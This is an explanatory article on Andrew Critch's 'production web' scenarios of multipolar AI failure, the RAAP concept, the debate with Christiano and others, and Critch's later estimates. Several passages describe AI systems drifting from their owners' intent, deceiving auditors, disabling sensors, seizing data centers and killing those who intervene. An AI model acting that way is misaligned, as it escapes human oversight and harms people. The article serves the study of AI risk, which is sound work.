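# Andrew Critch's "What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" and its production-web scenarios

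## The March 2021 post and its stories

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published on 31 March 2021, is an essay about how the spread of AI could lead to human extinction without any one person, company or machine causing it. Critch earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, and spent a year as an algorithmic stock trader before moving into AI safety research. When he published the essay, he worked at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which studies how to keep advanced AI beneficial to people.

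Critch had made the general point before. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a long research agenda he co-wrote, sorts safety problems by the number of human stakeholders delegating work and the number of AI systems they delegate it to. It questions whether it is enough to study the case of one person and one AI system. A follow-up essay in November 2020 argued for more research on settings with many parties but gave no concrete account of how people would come to die, and the March 2021 post supplies several.

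A multipolar scenario is a future in which several AI-enabled powers coexist and compete, whereas in a unipolar scenario a single power dominates. Take-off, the period in which AI goes from modest to transformative capability, can be slow or fast. All of Critch's stories are multipolar, some with a slow take-off and some with a fast one, though he asks readers not to dwell on the speed. An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its user or owner wants. Most technical work on extinction risk had concentrated on achieving this for one system at a time.

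### The first production web

The story that Critch labels v.1a begins "someday" with an algorithm that combines language processing and planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management assistants, programs that analyze a company's cash flows, workflows and communications and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers automate most of their own jobs by letting the software manage their staff directly, including resolving conflicts. The tools spread through nearly every industry and in some companies replace the chief executive. Companies that decline to use them fall behind those that do, so automation can now advance even if no one wants it in full.

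In Critch's story, the most automated companies work faster and can negotiate more deals at once, and they gradually build an economy of trade among themselves. This trade covers materials, real estate, construction and utilities. It also includes a new kind of "precision manufacturing" company whose robots can build almost anything, given the right materials, a site, some 3D printers and electricity. Together, these companies can supply whatever any of them needs. Critch calls this closed loop the production web, a group of fully automated companies that can run without human workers or customers. One member then develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management assistant, among other things. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

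Each company in the web roughly maximizes production in its sector. Its actual objective is a large, opaque network of parameters, which its makers tuned during the early boom to yield productive business practices. For a long while this suits everybody, since goods are plentiful and very cheap. But human-run banks are too slow for companies that close deals at machine speed, so the companies move to purely digital currencies, and auditors lose their paper trail. Even the boards of directors cannot tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". The law is little help, because antitrust policy follows the consumer welfare standard, under which the test is whether a company's conduct harms consumers, and consumers are better supplied than ever.

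People eventually agree that the companies' objectives are at odds with human survival, but by then the facilities are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have any reason to appease anyone, so less and less of what they do benefits humans. No machine attacks anyone in this version, but industry gradually uses up or destroys things that people need and machines do not, such as arable land, drinking water and eventually the oxygen in the air.

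Much of the story depends on competition being strict enough that no large part of the economy can stay half-automated. A later reviewer, who had made every alignment researcher they mentored study the post, found this assumption unconvincing because big companies can survive for a long time without being efficient and customers can turn against a product. The reviewer expected that more work on the scenarios could deal with most of these doubts. It is also unclear how the owners lose control of companies that are supposed to serve them, and several readers answered that the AI in the story is simply misaligned.

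### Same ending, different cast

Critch prints v.1b as an edited copy of v.1a, with deletions struck through and additions in bold. In this version, engineering is automated first. The new algorithm writes code from plain-language instructions, engineers automate their own jobs, and the software displaces chief technology officers instead of the chief executives it displaced in v.1a. Because companies still have to negotiate with customers and with each other, some use the coding assistant to build automated negotiators. Management is automated last, when a production-web company develops a "manager-assistant" that decides what to build next and instructs the coding software. The rest of the story is the same as in v.1a.

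In v.1c, banks and governments respond differently. Banks still struggle with the flow of transactions, but some automate themselves and keep the production web's business. Regulators sensibly demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend, how the spending relates to their objectives and how those objectives will benefit society. Then some countries loosen their rules to attract production-web companies, and their output and exports boom. Stricter countries either loosen theirs too or lose importance. Some citizens ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments find that this would require a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. This is the most useful variant because it rules out a remedy that might seem sufficient in v.1a. Regulators demand better records, but rivalry between countries undermines their efforts.

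The last version, v.1d, compresses the process into little more than a year. A fictional company, CoinMart, launches a digital currency called GasCoin. To increase the currency's use, it releases free software that bargains in natural language. Developers use the software to build decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which run as software with no human management. These DAOs look for profitable deals between other parties, broker them by email and take a cut through smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement's terms automatically. There are five DAOs by day 30 and dozens by day 60. By day 90, many can model human institutions, including the stock market, and some run their own AI research programs. DAOs start to leak true information about companies through anonymous news sites they control, choosing information that will make those companies more willing to make deals.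 By day 150, DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company.

In the second half of the year, a DAO that has done well on the stock market buys real-estate companies and builds free solar-powered homes, 10,000 a day at first and 100,000 a day by the twelfth month. Homeowners who might have called for regulation receive cars and yachts. Early in year two, a DAO brokers the abolition of nuclear weapons, sending armed drones to pressure some of the leaders. Three DAOs then start to cover the Earth with factories that build factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more a day until its resources run out, so one factory could in principle become about 60 million in ten days. To avoid a war, the three DAOs agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three cone-shaped sectors. The story ends almost word for word as v.1a does.

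Critch allows that a singleton, meaning one agency with no rivals, could also build such a cascade. He thinks it is more likely with several agencies, because competition selects for whoever produces fastest. He included fast stories partly because they contain the highest share of automated decisions, so a computer scientist can specify more of what happens in technical terms.

Critch tells one story four times to separate what changes from what stays the same. Managers or engineers may be automated first, banks may drop out or adapt, and the process may take many years or one, but competitive pressure to produce is present in every version. The variants cannot prove that this pressure leads to the ending, since Critch wrote the endings as well as the changes. But they make his claim easier to examine, because a reader can ask which change in the actors involved would have broken the sequence.

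### Robust agent-agnostic processes

The versions share what Critch calls a "robust agent-agnostic process" (RAAP), which tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps and resumes its course when something disturbs one of them. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them is distracted, the rest keep going and the straggler tries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because, although whoever is in front chooses the path and the others mostly follow, the walkers can trade places without changing the destination. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk everyone out of going than to separate the friend from the group. Critch suspects that, similarly, aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company may not stop the process, and may even be harder than changing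 the structure around it.

If a process is robust, Critch argues, there is probably a control loop behind it, a feedback mechanism that corrects deviations as a thermostat corrects room temperature. In the production web, the loop is competition. A company that slows down to consult people loses business to one that does not, so the economy returns to the faster method even after one company abandons it. The loop removes slower production processes, including humans. Someone who has identified it can predict that automated systems will tend to replace people, but not which jobs will go first or whether banks will adapt or disappear. Critch traces such loops to the rules under which agents interact. He therefore places the prevention of bad RAAPs under mechanism design, the branch of economics that works out rules under which self-interested participants produce a desired result.

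Nothing in the production web has to plan or want the outcome, and Critch is not claiming that the market is a kind of mind. He advises against treating RAAPs as agents because he thinks it would cause more confusion than it is worth, but he offers an informal definition for readers who insist. Under that definition, an agent R is a RAAP running on agents A₁ to Aₙ if the boundary between R and its surroundings cuts across the boundaries of those host agents, and if R tends to keep functioning when someone interferes with it at the level of one host.

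Critch gives no formal test for a RAAP in the post. He does not specify how many of the agents must be replaceable, or how large a disturbance the process must survive, for the name to apply. The concept is broad enough to include both wars and economies, which he calls "relatively obvious" cases. It is therefore more useful as an instruction to look for feedback loops than as a hypothesis to test against data. Critch says that some RAAPs are good, and he endorses a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for market-like competition among providers of AI regulation, which he reads as an attempt to set up a RAAP that would protect society. He also admires what social scientists call high-reliability organizations, which he thinks keep operating because of beneficial processes and control loops that do not depend on any one person.

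### The Flash Wars

Two short war stories illustrate the concept outside the economy. Countries A and B each develop AI that monitors foreign arsenals, hoping to deter each other. In the first version, both countries set their systems to respond to any perceived attack by annihilating the enemy and its allies. A's system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone. In the second version, human teams monitor the systems' output, with public instructions to retaliate in the same way. A malfunction misinforms one of the teams, and the resulting war again kills everyone. Both versions involve the practice of deterring major threats with major threats.

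Critch agrees that this is an accident and that more reliable detectors would make it less likely, but he considers the label incomplete. A false alarm kills everyone only where two distrustful countries have already promised to annihilate each other and have no way to de-escalate, so the same event can be both a harmful accident and a harmful RAAP. The human version of the story is open to doubt because it works only if the team obeys. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of American missiles to be false and reported it as a malfunction. If one officer's judgment can change the outcome, the process depends more on its particular agents than the story implies. Critch thinks a slower war would leave more chances for someone to make peace, but that it could still end in extinction if each side reluctantly kept building more autonomous weapons to use against the other's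 population.

### Structural risk, the ascended economy and Moloch

Critch suggests the term "structural risk" for the background condition in the Flash Wars, borrowing it from Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). The two political scientists had objected to the habit of sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents, because both categories cover only the last step before the harm. One of their examples is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision, but engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argue that in many such situations, changing one agent's behavior would barely change the level of risk. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what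 made the slope so steep than what set it off.

This is very close to a RAAP. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), Whittlestone and a co-author call the avalanche point "essentially the same idea" and stress that structural risk is a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse, rather than a fixed list of dangers. Critch sees a difference because he thinks Zwetsloot and Dafoe pay little attention to the control loops that make a process likely to arise and persist. In the avalanche example, many different skiers could trigger the same slide, so it is agent-agnostic, but a slope that has been shoveled flat does not become steep again by itself, whereas a market that loses one fast competitor soon gains another.

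Scott Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) is a clear precursor to the production web story. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The company replaces its inventor with a genetic algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business software. A fund run by an algorithm comes to own the company, and its batteries end up in trucks that haul raw materials for other companies of the same kind. Each replacement is a sound business decision, but by the end no human purpose is left. In a simpler example, one company makes mining robots out of steel and another uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could go on trading forever, whether or not anyone else wanted either product.

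Alexander doubted his own picture. He reasoned that the first companies must sell to humans and later ones must sell to those companies, so everything should trace back to human demand unless a closed loop forms by accident. He did worry that a hundred layers of companies, each slightly misaligned with the one it serves, could leave the last badly misaligned with people. But he expected superintelligent AI to arrive before such an economy had time to grow. In Critch's version, the loop needs no accident, because companies join it to trade faster with other automated companies. They keep selling to humans until late in the story. Critch also stresses that it hardly matters which agent carries out which step, a point Alexander leaves aside. Alexander's objection still has some force, because if demand comes from human owners and customers, someone has to explain how they drop out.

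Another of Alexander's terms, "Moloch", comes from the poet Allen Ginsberg. In a 2014 essay, Alexander asked who keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it, and answered rhetorically with the name of the ancient god. The name covers any contest in which people must sacrifice something they value or lose to those who do, from arms races to overfishing. Several of Critch's colleagues thought of Moloch when he described the production web to them. Moloch overlaps heavily with the idea of a RAAP, but it stands only for bad outcomes, whereas a RAAP may be harmless or useful, like the walk to the restaurant.

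Critch credits several other predecessors. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues had modeled AI companies that race to the bottom on safety, where any company that keeps its standards falls behind; later work by Will Hunt pointed out that industries have also raced to the top. Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* is about how societies get stuck. The sociologist Charles Perrow contributed the idea of tightly coupled systems, in which one failure quickly spreads to the next part. Critch adds that building such systems is itself a RAAP, since each tight coupling tends to require more of them to patch its problems. Katja Grace had written about Bob, a businessman whose AI makes his company thrive but sacrifices the long-term future, an outcome that required both Bob's choice and the AI's values. Critch thought this literature lacked engineering. Researchers who thought in technical terms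 about extinction seemed to him to be almost entirely different people from those who thought in technical terms about group-level processes, for instance in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several AI systems learn by interacting.

### Two kinds of remedy

Critch describes two ways to explain a production-web story if it came true. One is that many agents destroyed humanity together, each playing a significant part and none being the main cause. The other is that competitive pressure to produce gave rise to processes that excluded humans, first from control and then from existence. He regards these as compatible descriptions of the same events at different levels, like chemical and biological descriptions of a human body.

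The first description suggests making sure that all the agents have strong enough preferences against the marginalization and extinction of humans. The second suggests reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and introducing ways of interacting that are demonstrably more cooperative. Critch calls the two remedies complementary and "arguably necessary", so he is not proposing to drop work on the agents themselves. He thinks the second remedy is neglected. Its problems seem tractable to him, but he does not expect to convince anyone in this post that they are. He leaves it to later work to determine what level of competition would be tolerable in a given industry, and what the companies and other parties there would need to see before they accepted a new arrangement as more cooperative.

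## The dispute over whether aligned AI would prevent the outcome

The longest exchanges in the 64 comments on Critch's post were about whether anyone would still need to reduce competitive pressure if every AI system were intent-aligned. Participants used the term "single-single alignment" for the intent alignment of one system with one principal. Critch's main critics thought such alignment would be enough to prevent the production web.

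### Why an aligned company would fail its owners

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, read the stories as cases of ordinary misalignment. She wrote that the management assistants and DAOs "are not aligned to the goals of their respective, individual users/owners". She agreed that many AI systems, each aligned with a different user, could produce a tragedy of the commons, in which each acts sensibly and every user ends up worse off than necessary. But she did not find that mechanism in the stories. Critch replied that this mechanism was what he had in mind, and asked her to point to a single decision that showed a system working against its user.

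Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had recently left OpenAI, also thought the stories suggested misalignment, though he noted that they contain few concrete decisions to judge. He asked why a company would maximize production if its AI served its shareholders, who want production only for what it brings them. He argued that an aligned company would also automate fully, trade with other automated companies and produce about as efficiently as possible, but he could not see when it would start using its resources against its owners' interests. If food or oxygen ran short, its AI should put as much effort into securing them as into building factories. Long before any shortage, an aligned automated chief executive would explain to the board what was happening.

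One commenter objected that companies today maximize the value of their shares, which is not the same as their shareholders' welfare. A company can raise its share price by poisoning the society its shareholders live in, or by destroying a rival they also own shares in. An AI that faithfully pursued a company's present goal could therefore harm the company's owners without malfunctioning. The gap is real, but Christiano could answer that such an AI is aligned with a share price and not with any person.

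Critch's own answer described the decline of what he called "alignment check-ins". At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly and the directors correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them more and more often. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the directors' wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead because "done is better than perfect". Each board thus endorses every step of its own company's drift. Every board wishes the others would stop, but nobody arranges an agreement, and antitrust law may stand in the way. Critch admitted that he should have used the term "bargaining failure" in the post, meaning an outcome that all parties consider worse than an available agreement that they did not make or could not enforce. In his account, by the time people run short of water and air, the companies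 have bargained successfully over production, which is a simple objective, but not over human values, which are complex.

Christiano disagreed, writing that an AI which keeps its board content while moving ever further from what the directors really want is "a paradigm example of being misaligned". He said the same of an AI that behaves well only when someone can check, while understanding that its other actions will kill the people it works for. He argued that such systems know they could do much better for their principals and do not care. He thought the obvious improvement was for the companies to benefit their shareholders, and that reducing competition was irrelevant.

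Another reader suspected that Christiano and Critch had different kinds of check-ins in mind. An AI that needs check-ins starts out only slightly misaligned if one team can complete each within a couple of days, but it was never close to aligned if each takes a large part of the labor that went into training it. The reader guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as AI grew more capable, while Critch expected them to stay easy but become too slow for the market.

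This would explain much of the disagreement about the early part of the story, since an AI that sincerely wants to help its board may guess wrong about what the board wants because it has stopped asking. It cannot explain the ending, because an AI would know without asking that the board members want to keep breathing. Critch's ending requires either AIs that no longer care about their owners or competition so severe that a company cannot spare the resources to keep its owners alive.

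### Alignment as a matter of degree

Part of the dispute was over the word "aligned". Christiano tended to call a system either aligned or misaligned, while Critch treated alignment as a quantity that research can increase but will not perfect. Critch thought it dangerous to round a number slightly below 1 up to 1. He pointed out that 1 to the millionth power is still 1, but 0.9999 to the millionth power "very much isn't" (it is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴).

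Suppose 0.9999 is the fraction of an owner's intentions that survives each decision. Critch's result then follows only if the losses multiply and nobody repairs them. Under those conditions, half the alignment is gone after about 6,900 decisions. If the errors do not build on one another, a million decisions at the same accuracy include about 100 bad ones, which a large company could survive unless one was catastrophic. A review that restored full alignment after every 1,000 decisions would also keep the fraction above 0.90 indefinitely. Critch's check-ins are such reviews, so his arithmetic applies to a company that has abolished them, and he needs a separate argument that companies would do so. The example is sound as a warning against rounding, which is how he offered it.

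Critch also considered whether a sufficiently well-aligned system might correct its own remaining errors and converge on perfect alignment. He doubted that many systems would start close enough for this to happen, or that anyone could define "close enough" without considering what other parties were demanding in negotiations. Christiano was willing to discuss alignment as a matter of degree, but he did not think this answered his objection to the stories, which in his view are risky "precisely to the extent that these systems are misaligned".

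### The cost of continuing to serve people

Critch also argued that competition favors whoever uses resources only to acquire more. Anyone who also wants, for example, people to have good relationships with their children will use some resources on that and fall behind. Christiano agreed that competition pushes in this direction but thought the effect would be very slow. They disagreed about the overhead of human values, the share of resources or speed that a competitor gives up by continuing to serve and consult humans.

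Christiano gave an example in which the average savings rate is 99%, yours is 95%, and the economy grows 10,000-fold. He estimated that your share of the world's wealth would fall by about half. If everyone earns the same return on savings, wealth grows at a rate proportional to the savings rate. Your wealth then grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), so your share is multiplied by 10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1), or about 0.69. The loss is therefore under a third, which helps Christiano's case. At these savings rates, your share would not halve until the economy had grown about 28 million-fold.

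The result is very sensitive to the savings rate, however:

| Your savings rate (average 99%) | Your share, as a multiple of what it was | Growth of your own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.69 | 6,900-fold |
| 90% | 0.43 | 4,300-fold |
| 50% | 0.01 | 105-fold |
| 25% | 0.001 | 10-fold |

Christiano put the world's current savings rate at 25%. People who kept to that rate while machines saved 99% would end up with a thousandth of their original share, though they would be ten times richer. Whether such a small share is fatal depends on whether richer parties can take what people live on. Christiano said war and insecure property rights were the most obvious ways competition could cause harm, and he wanted to discuss the treaties that might prevent them. He also pointed out that taxes usually move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than a gap of four percentage points does.

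The same formula applies to speed, which matters more than saving in Critch's stories. If consulting people halves a company's growth rate, its share falls to 1% by the time its rivals have grown 10,000-fold. Christiano's figures measure the cost of keeping people safe and comfortable, which Critch agreed is tiny in the long run. Critch expected the difficulty of coordinating with competitors to be a heavier burden early in a take-off. Christiano saw imperfect alignment as the main source of overhead, and an AI that understood its owners well would need to consult them less often. Neither man estimated how much growth a company would lose by waiting for human decisions, though that figure could settle the dispute in favor of either.

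### Subculture A′

Christiano pressed Critch to name the advantage that entities without human values would have. Critch replied with a story about two competing cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture, A′, comes to care more about efficient business than about people. A′ makes A more productive, for instance by developing fully automated companies, but the change is too subtle to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and regulate it. By the time A threatens B, A's leaders have little power over A′, and B lets a similar subculture grow in order to keep up. The technology in this story is aligned with its owners, who no longer care whether humanity survives and who eventually lose control as well. The story differs considerably from the production web, where the boards are worried and the companies' objectives are opaque.

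Christiano still wanted to know why A′ would beat people who care about human flourishing but also invest for the future. A′ might gain speed by accepting misaligned AI, but Critch had ruled that out. A′ might also invest more, but B could give everyone a rapidly rising standard of living with a small fraction of its wealth. The remaining explanation Christiano considered was a suggestion by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, that groups coordinate better when their members share the same values. For example, researchers who share their users' goals can give results away, while others restrict access and haggle over the price.

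Critch adopted Dai's idea and called it an important RAAP. He argued that people in B who want influence will often find it easiest to copy A′ or invest in it, and that the growing number of A′-like organizations can then work together because they all want power. Christiano objected that the companies in the production web are rivals. If the United States and China both have widget industries, an American company that shares its methods freely with Chinese competitors will do worse than one that sells them for as much as it can get, so the market selects against sharing. Selling the methods also serves the United States better than giving them away.

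Critch answered that two monopolies able to negotiate quickly might agree to charge each other less if both gained. He added that the parts of a company that succeed at bargaining will be the fast and simple ones, which are less aligned with human existence than the company as a whole. But companies that serve people could make the same deal. To explain why producers would overwhelm everyone else, Critch needs a form of cooperation that is easier for producers than for their human owners. When Christiano asked for a concrete example, Critch gave only the deal between monopolies. He planned to sort out the confusion in a new post.

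### Honest advisers and the great powers

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term effects of AI, argued that governments would step in. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan at the time produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, and AI and computing were even more concentrated. These powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If alignment works well enough that leaders' AI advisers will not lie about a coming extermination, those advisers will tell the leaders that they are about to die along with everyone else. Each government can then suppress dangerous companies at home, and the major powers are few enough to bargain with each other and rich enough to accept a large slowdown while staying ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman thought their motive would resemble the fear of nuclear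 war more than the motive for an ideal climate policy. He allowed that his argument would fail if AI let tiny companies or countries match the superpowers before anyone could block them.

This directly challenges v.1c, in which rivalry between countries undermines regulation. The governments in v.1c consider a shutdown only when it would mean civil war, so honest advisers would have to see the danger before then, and leaders would have to believe them.

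Critch responded by asking Shulman for a probability and giving his own. He put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures racing to the bottom this century, each gradually giving up control over its technology until humanity involuntarily went extinct. He gave a unipolar takeover of the world at most about a 3% chance. He wrote that both estimates had fallen significantly over the previous three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were pressing to regulate the industry. The estimates show that Critch considered the multipolar race the greater danger, but they are not evidence of a flaw in Shulman's mechanism.

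Shulman accepted that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, though he thought they probably would not. He also thought it quite possible that software from several companies or countries would rebel. But he believed reasonably effective alignment would still remove "a supermajority of the risk". He doubted the value of technical work on cooperation between AI systems, since aligned systems could do that work themselves once they were smart enough. Kosoy made a similar argument, adding that uncooperative systems would have a reason to modify themselves if they saw even a small chance that their peers would do the same. She thought this was plausible but needed much more research.

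A commenter then described a Flash War that could happen without reckless leaders or badly misaligned AI. Two countries delegate military decisions to AI systems whose goals mostly match their leaders' but that are bad at this task. The systems make hair-trigger commitments to retaliate, tell their leaders about them, and persuade them in good faith that this is the best strategy. Something triggers the commitments, and the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene.

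Shulman found it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems, and he expected any AI that powerful to be decent at forecasting the risk. The commenter replied that leaders might see their systems excel in other fields and wrongly assume they would excel in this one. Even leaders who could take back control might decide during a war that the machines were better placed to fight it. The commenter's scenario is the best counterexample in the thread to the claim that intent alignment is enough, because intent alignment concerns what a system tries to do, not how well it does it. The scenario applies mainly to systems capable enough to win more trust from leaders than they deserve, and it does not bear on the production web.

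### Christiano's companion story

Critch's post prompted Christiano to publish *Another (outer) alignment failure story* in April 2021, a few months after he wrote it. Much of the story resembles a production web. Machine-learning systems run factories, design robots, choose investments and buy weapons. People no longer understand the decisions, so they judge the systems by results. Nobody dares to stop alone, because a country that did would become militarily irrelevant.

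The early failures are small. A financial adviser puts a client into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report fake revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the reports from it look good. People respond sensibly by penalizing any deception discovered later, adding cameras and auditing the auditors. Regulations and treaties also appear to work. But all of this trains the machines to ensure that nobody reports a problem. In the end they disable or deceive the sensors, seize the data centers, falsify the records to look good, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

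When Critch asked which machines were misaligned, Christiano answered that all of them were, because each searches for plans that people will judge good in hindsight, whether or not people actually get what they want. He rejected the reading that helpful machines fail because of how they interact. "Outer" in his story's title refers to the assumption that the machines pursue a natural extension of what their makers trained them to do, which he considered one of the least realistic parts of the story. He also said that in the story alignment is harder, society more competent, and the outcome worse than he expected.

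Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized both stories for his *Alignment Newsletter*, found them very similar. Critch presents the disaster mainly as a failure of coordination and Christiano as a failure of intent alignment, but Shah thought neither story would remain very plausible if people eliminated either failure or made it much less severe. Critch agreed. On this view, alignment would prevent the production web, as Christiano argues, but so would a good enough bargain, as Critch argues, and the practical dispute is over which is easier to achieve. Shah guessed that technical researchers would do more good by working on alignment, although he thought a person's own interest in the topic mattered more.

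### Concessions and later reviews

Later in the discussion, Critch said he was not asking Christiano or other alignment researchers to change fields. He was advising newcomers, because he expected large technology companies to keep trying to make their systems do what the companies want, whereas almost nobody concerned about extinction worked on cooperation. Christiano pointed out that the companies in the story are trying to do this and failing. Critch conceded that better alignment technology at any given date would be good and would complement better technology for cooperation. He summed up the problem as "failing to cooperate on alignment", and Christiano thought this meant they broadly agreed.

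Christiano had granted from the start of that exchange that aligned systems are not automatically good at bargaining. In comments on his own story, he wrote that AI poses many existential risks beyond intent alignment, but that solving intent alignment would be enough to avoid the production web. He supported work on society's ability to cooperate, but preferred studying existing human institutions and ranked multi-agent reinforcement learning well below that.

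Critch and Christiano did not resolve their disagreement over how reliability affects decisions to deploy AI. Critch had argued in an earlier discussion that reliability dominates these decisions, yet the people in his story adopt less reliable systems because those systems are more capable. He explained that reliability only has to pass a threshold. By default, he expected companies to set it high enough for a system to protect its owners' competitive advantage, which is lower than what a global economy would need to keep humans alive. Christiano doubted that they could settle this in a comment thread. Critch agreed, noting that companies keep much of the relevant information under nondisclosure agreements.

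Later reviews of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* divided along similar lines. The reviewer who doubted that competition is as strict as the stories assume still called it one of the most important posts ever written about AI catastrophe, because it shows that disaster does not require an agent that takes over the world. The reviewer credited the idea to the researcher Eric Drexler but thought Critch had made it readable and connected it to sociology. Another reader replied that most of the problem is about agency and that the post was "a distraction" from it. That reader sided with Kosoy and Christiano, but agreed that the post was well written and that Critch had shown that some important problems have nothing to do with agency.

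## From the production web to gradual disempowerment

In 2023 Critch retold the production web story with Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify the ways AI could harm a whole society by who is accountable for the harm. In five of their six categories the technology has identifiable creators, who may misjudge its effects, ignore the harm or intend it. The production web illustrates the remaining one, "diffusion of responsibility", in which no company, state or other unified group is primarily accountable. Their real-world example is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People reversed that damage afterwards. In the production web they cannot, and Critch and Russell summarize why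 in four steps:

1. AI spreads while it benefits the people who use it.
2. Institutions gradually hand control to AI, because competition rewards fast internal decisions and because automated companies close deals fastest with one another.
3. People fail to agree on when, and by how much, to slow the process down or stop it.
4. Once the companies form a closed loop, neither production nor consumption gives them a reason to protect people, and they eventually do harm.

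The third step makes the bargaining failure explicit and changes where each company's objective comes from. In the 2021 story, each company roughly maximized production. Now its AI learns its goals by imitating human business leaders, and ends up with a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status. This is a more believable origin for a bad objective, since executives do pursue size and status. It also partly supports Christiano's position, because an AI that has copied an executive's desire for market share is not aligned with the shareholders.

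The other change is to the ending, where people must decide when and how to physically shut down the web. At best they succeed and face decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. At worst they fight a war against the companies, or die before they can organize a defense. The argument therefore no longer depends on extinction being certain, only on people relying on the web too heavily to stop using it without serious harm. Critch and Russell compare this to the fossil fuel industry, which people built and now struggle even to regulate.

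Their remedies are more specific than those of 2021. They want governments to regulate algorithms as they regulate food and drugs, and one or more institutions to monitor the "algorithmic economy" as a whole, including whether humanity could still shut it down. Auditing single companies would not be enough, since the harm may come from a pattern that no one company can see. They concede that rules adopted in only a few places may only change where harmful algorithms run, and the same problem defeats the regulators in v.1c.

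### Industrial dehumanization

In October 2024 Critch attached probabilities and dates to the story while explaining why he had started a healthcare company. He thought it 80% likely that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all human work, would arrive before the end of 2029. He gave humanity about a 15% chance of surviving the transition and divided the other 85% between two paths:

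| Path to extinction | Probability | When it most likely becomes inevitable | Last deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of one of the first AGI systems | 35% | Before 2030 (28 of the 35 points) | Before 2040 |
| Industrial dehumanization | 50% | 2030 to 2040 (40 of the 50 points) | 2040 to 2050 |

The paths do not overlap, so the figures imply that if humanity survives the first AGI systems, it still has a 77% chance (50 out of 65) of dying out by the slower path. Both estimates are much higher than the ones he gave Shulman in 2021, though the categories differ slightly. These are personal judgments, and he showed no calculation behind them.

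Industrial dehumanization is the gradual automation of industries until an economy without humans can sustain itself. Critch distinguishes a "machine economy" of mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight, which grows, from a "human economy" of healthcare, agriculture, education and entertainment, which declines. The industries are much the same as in the production web, but the cause is different. In the 2021 discussion nobody wanted the race, whereas in 2024 Critch called industrial dehumanization "effectively consensual" for a small fraction of people. He expected 1 to 10% of humans to tolerate it and to gain power by doing so, until they also died.

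Obedient AI cannot prevent this, because it obeys those people as well. This gives Critch an answer to Kosoy's and Christiano's complaint that the systems in his stories work against their own users, since here they don't have to. But the other 90 to 99% of people also have obedient AI. One commenter pointed out that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold a large majority of economic and political power. The commenter thought the main obstacle would be agreeing that the danger existed and what to do about it, and that AI could help with both. For Critch to be right, the tolerant minority has to grow richer or stronger than everyone else, and he again doesn't say clearly where its advantage would come from.

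His remedy is for humanity to lobby for its interests as an industry does. Businesses that earn money by keeping people alive and well have a commercial interest in laws that do the same, so he wants those businesses to take a good share of the gains from AI while they can. He chose healthcare partly because a lead in medicine should frighten a rival country less than a lead in education or entertainment, either of which could be used for propaganda. Developers of healthcare AI also have to work out how it can look after people while respecting their autonomy and consent. Critch has a stake in this argument, since his company sells AI-assisted research and advocacy to patients.

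A commenter asked how people could keep this kind of influence without economic, political or military power to enforce it. Critch answered that they could not. He wrote that, almost by definition, humans have to keep some power over machines to avoid extinction, and that in healthcare they still have some as the final customers. So the plan can at most preserve power that people already have. Another commenter doubted it could do even that, because anything specific to humans would soon be tiny compared with industries that grow at machine speed.

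The first commenter also suspected that fast AI would make the slow route redundant, because technology advanced enough for industrial dehumanization would also let somebody kill everyone quickly, on purpose or by accident, even if the AI itself stayed under control. Critch replied that his 35% already included every case that starts with a loss of control, and he agreed that if everyone were dead by 2035, loss of control would be the most likely reason. His reply explains how he divided the probabilities, but not why people with AI under control and such destructive weapons would survive long enough to die from something as slow as running out of farmland. Critch does list armed conflict among the ways the slow path could end, so part of his 50% may cover fairly sudden outcomes.

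### Successionism and the dispute of November 2026

Critch calls the tolerant minority's attitude successionism, the acceptance that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. He lists several motives for it. Some people hate humanity, put their own goals or their tribe's ahead of everyone's survival, or do not look past the next few years. Others regard AI systems as humanity's children, fall in love with one, or think a transhumanist future is worth the sacrifice. He argues that such people can work together without saying which kind of successionist they are.

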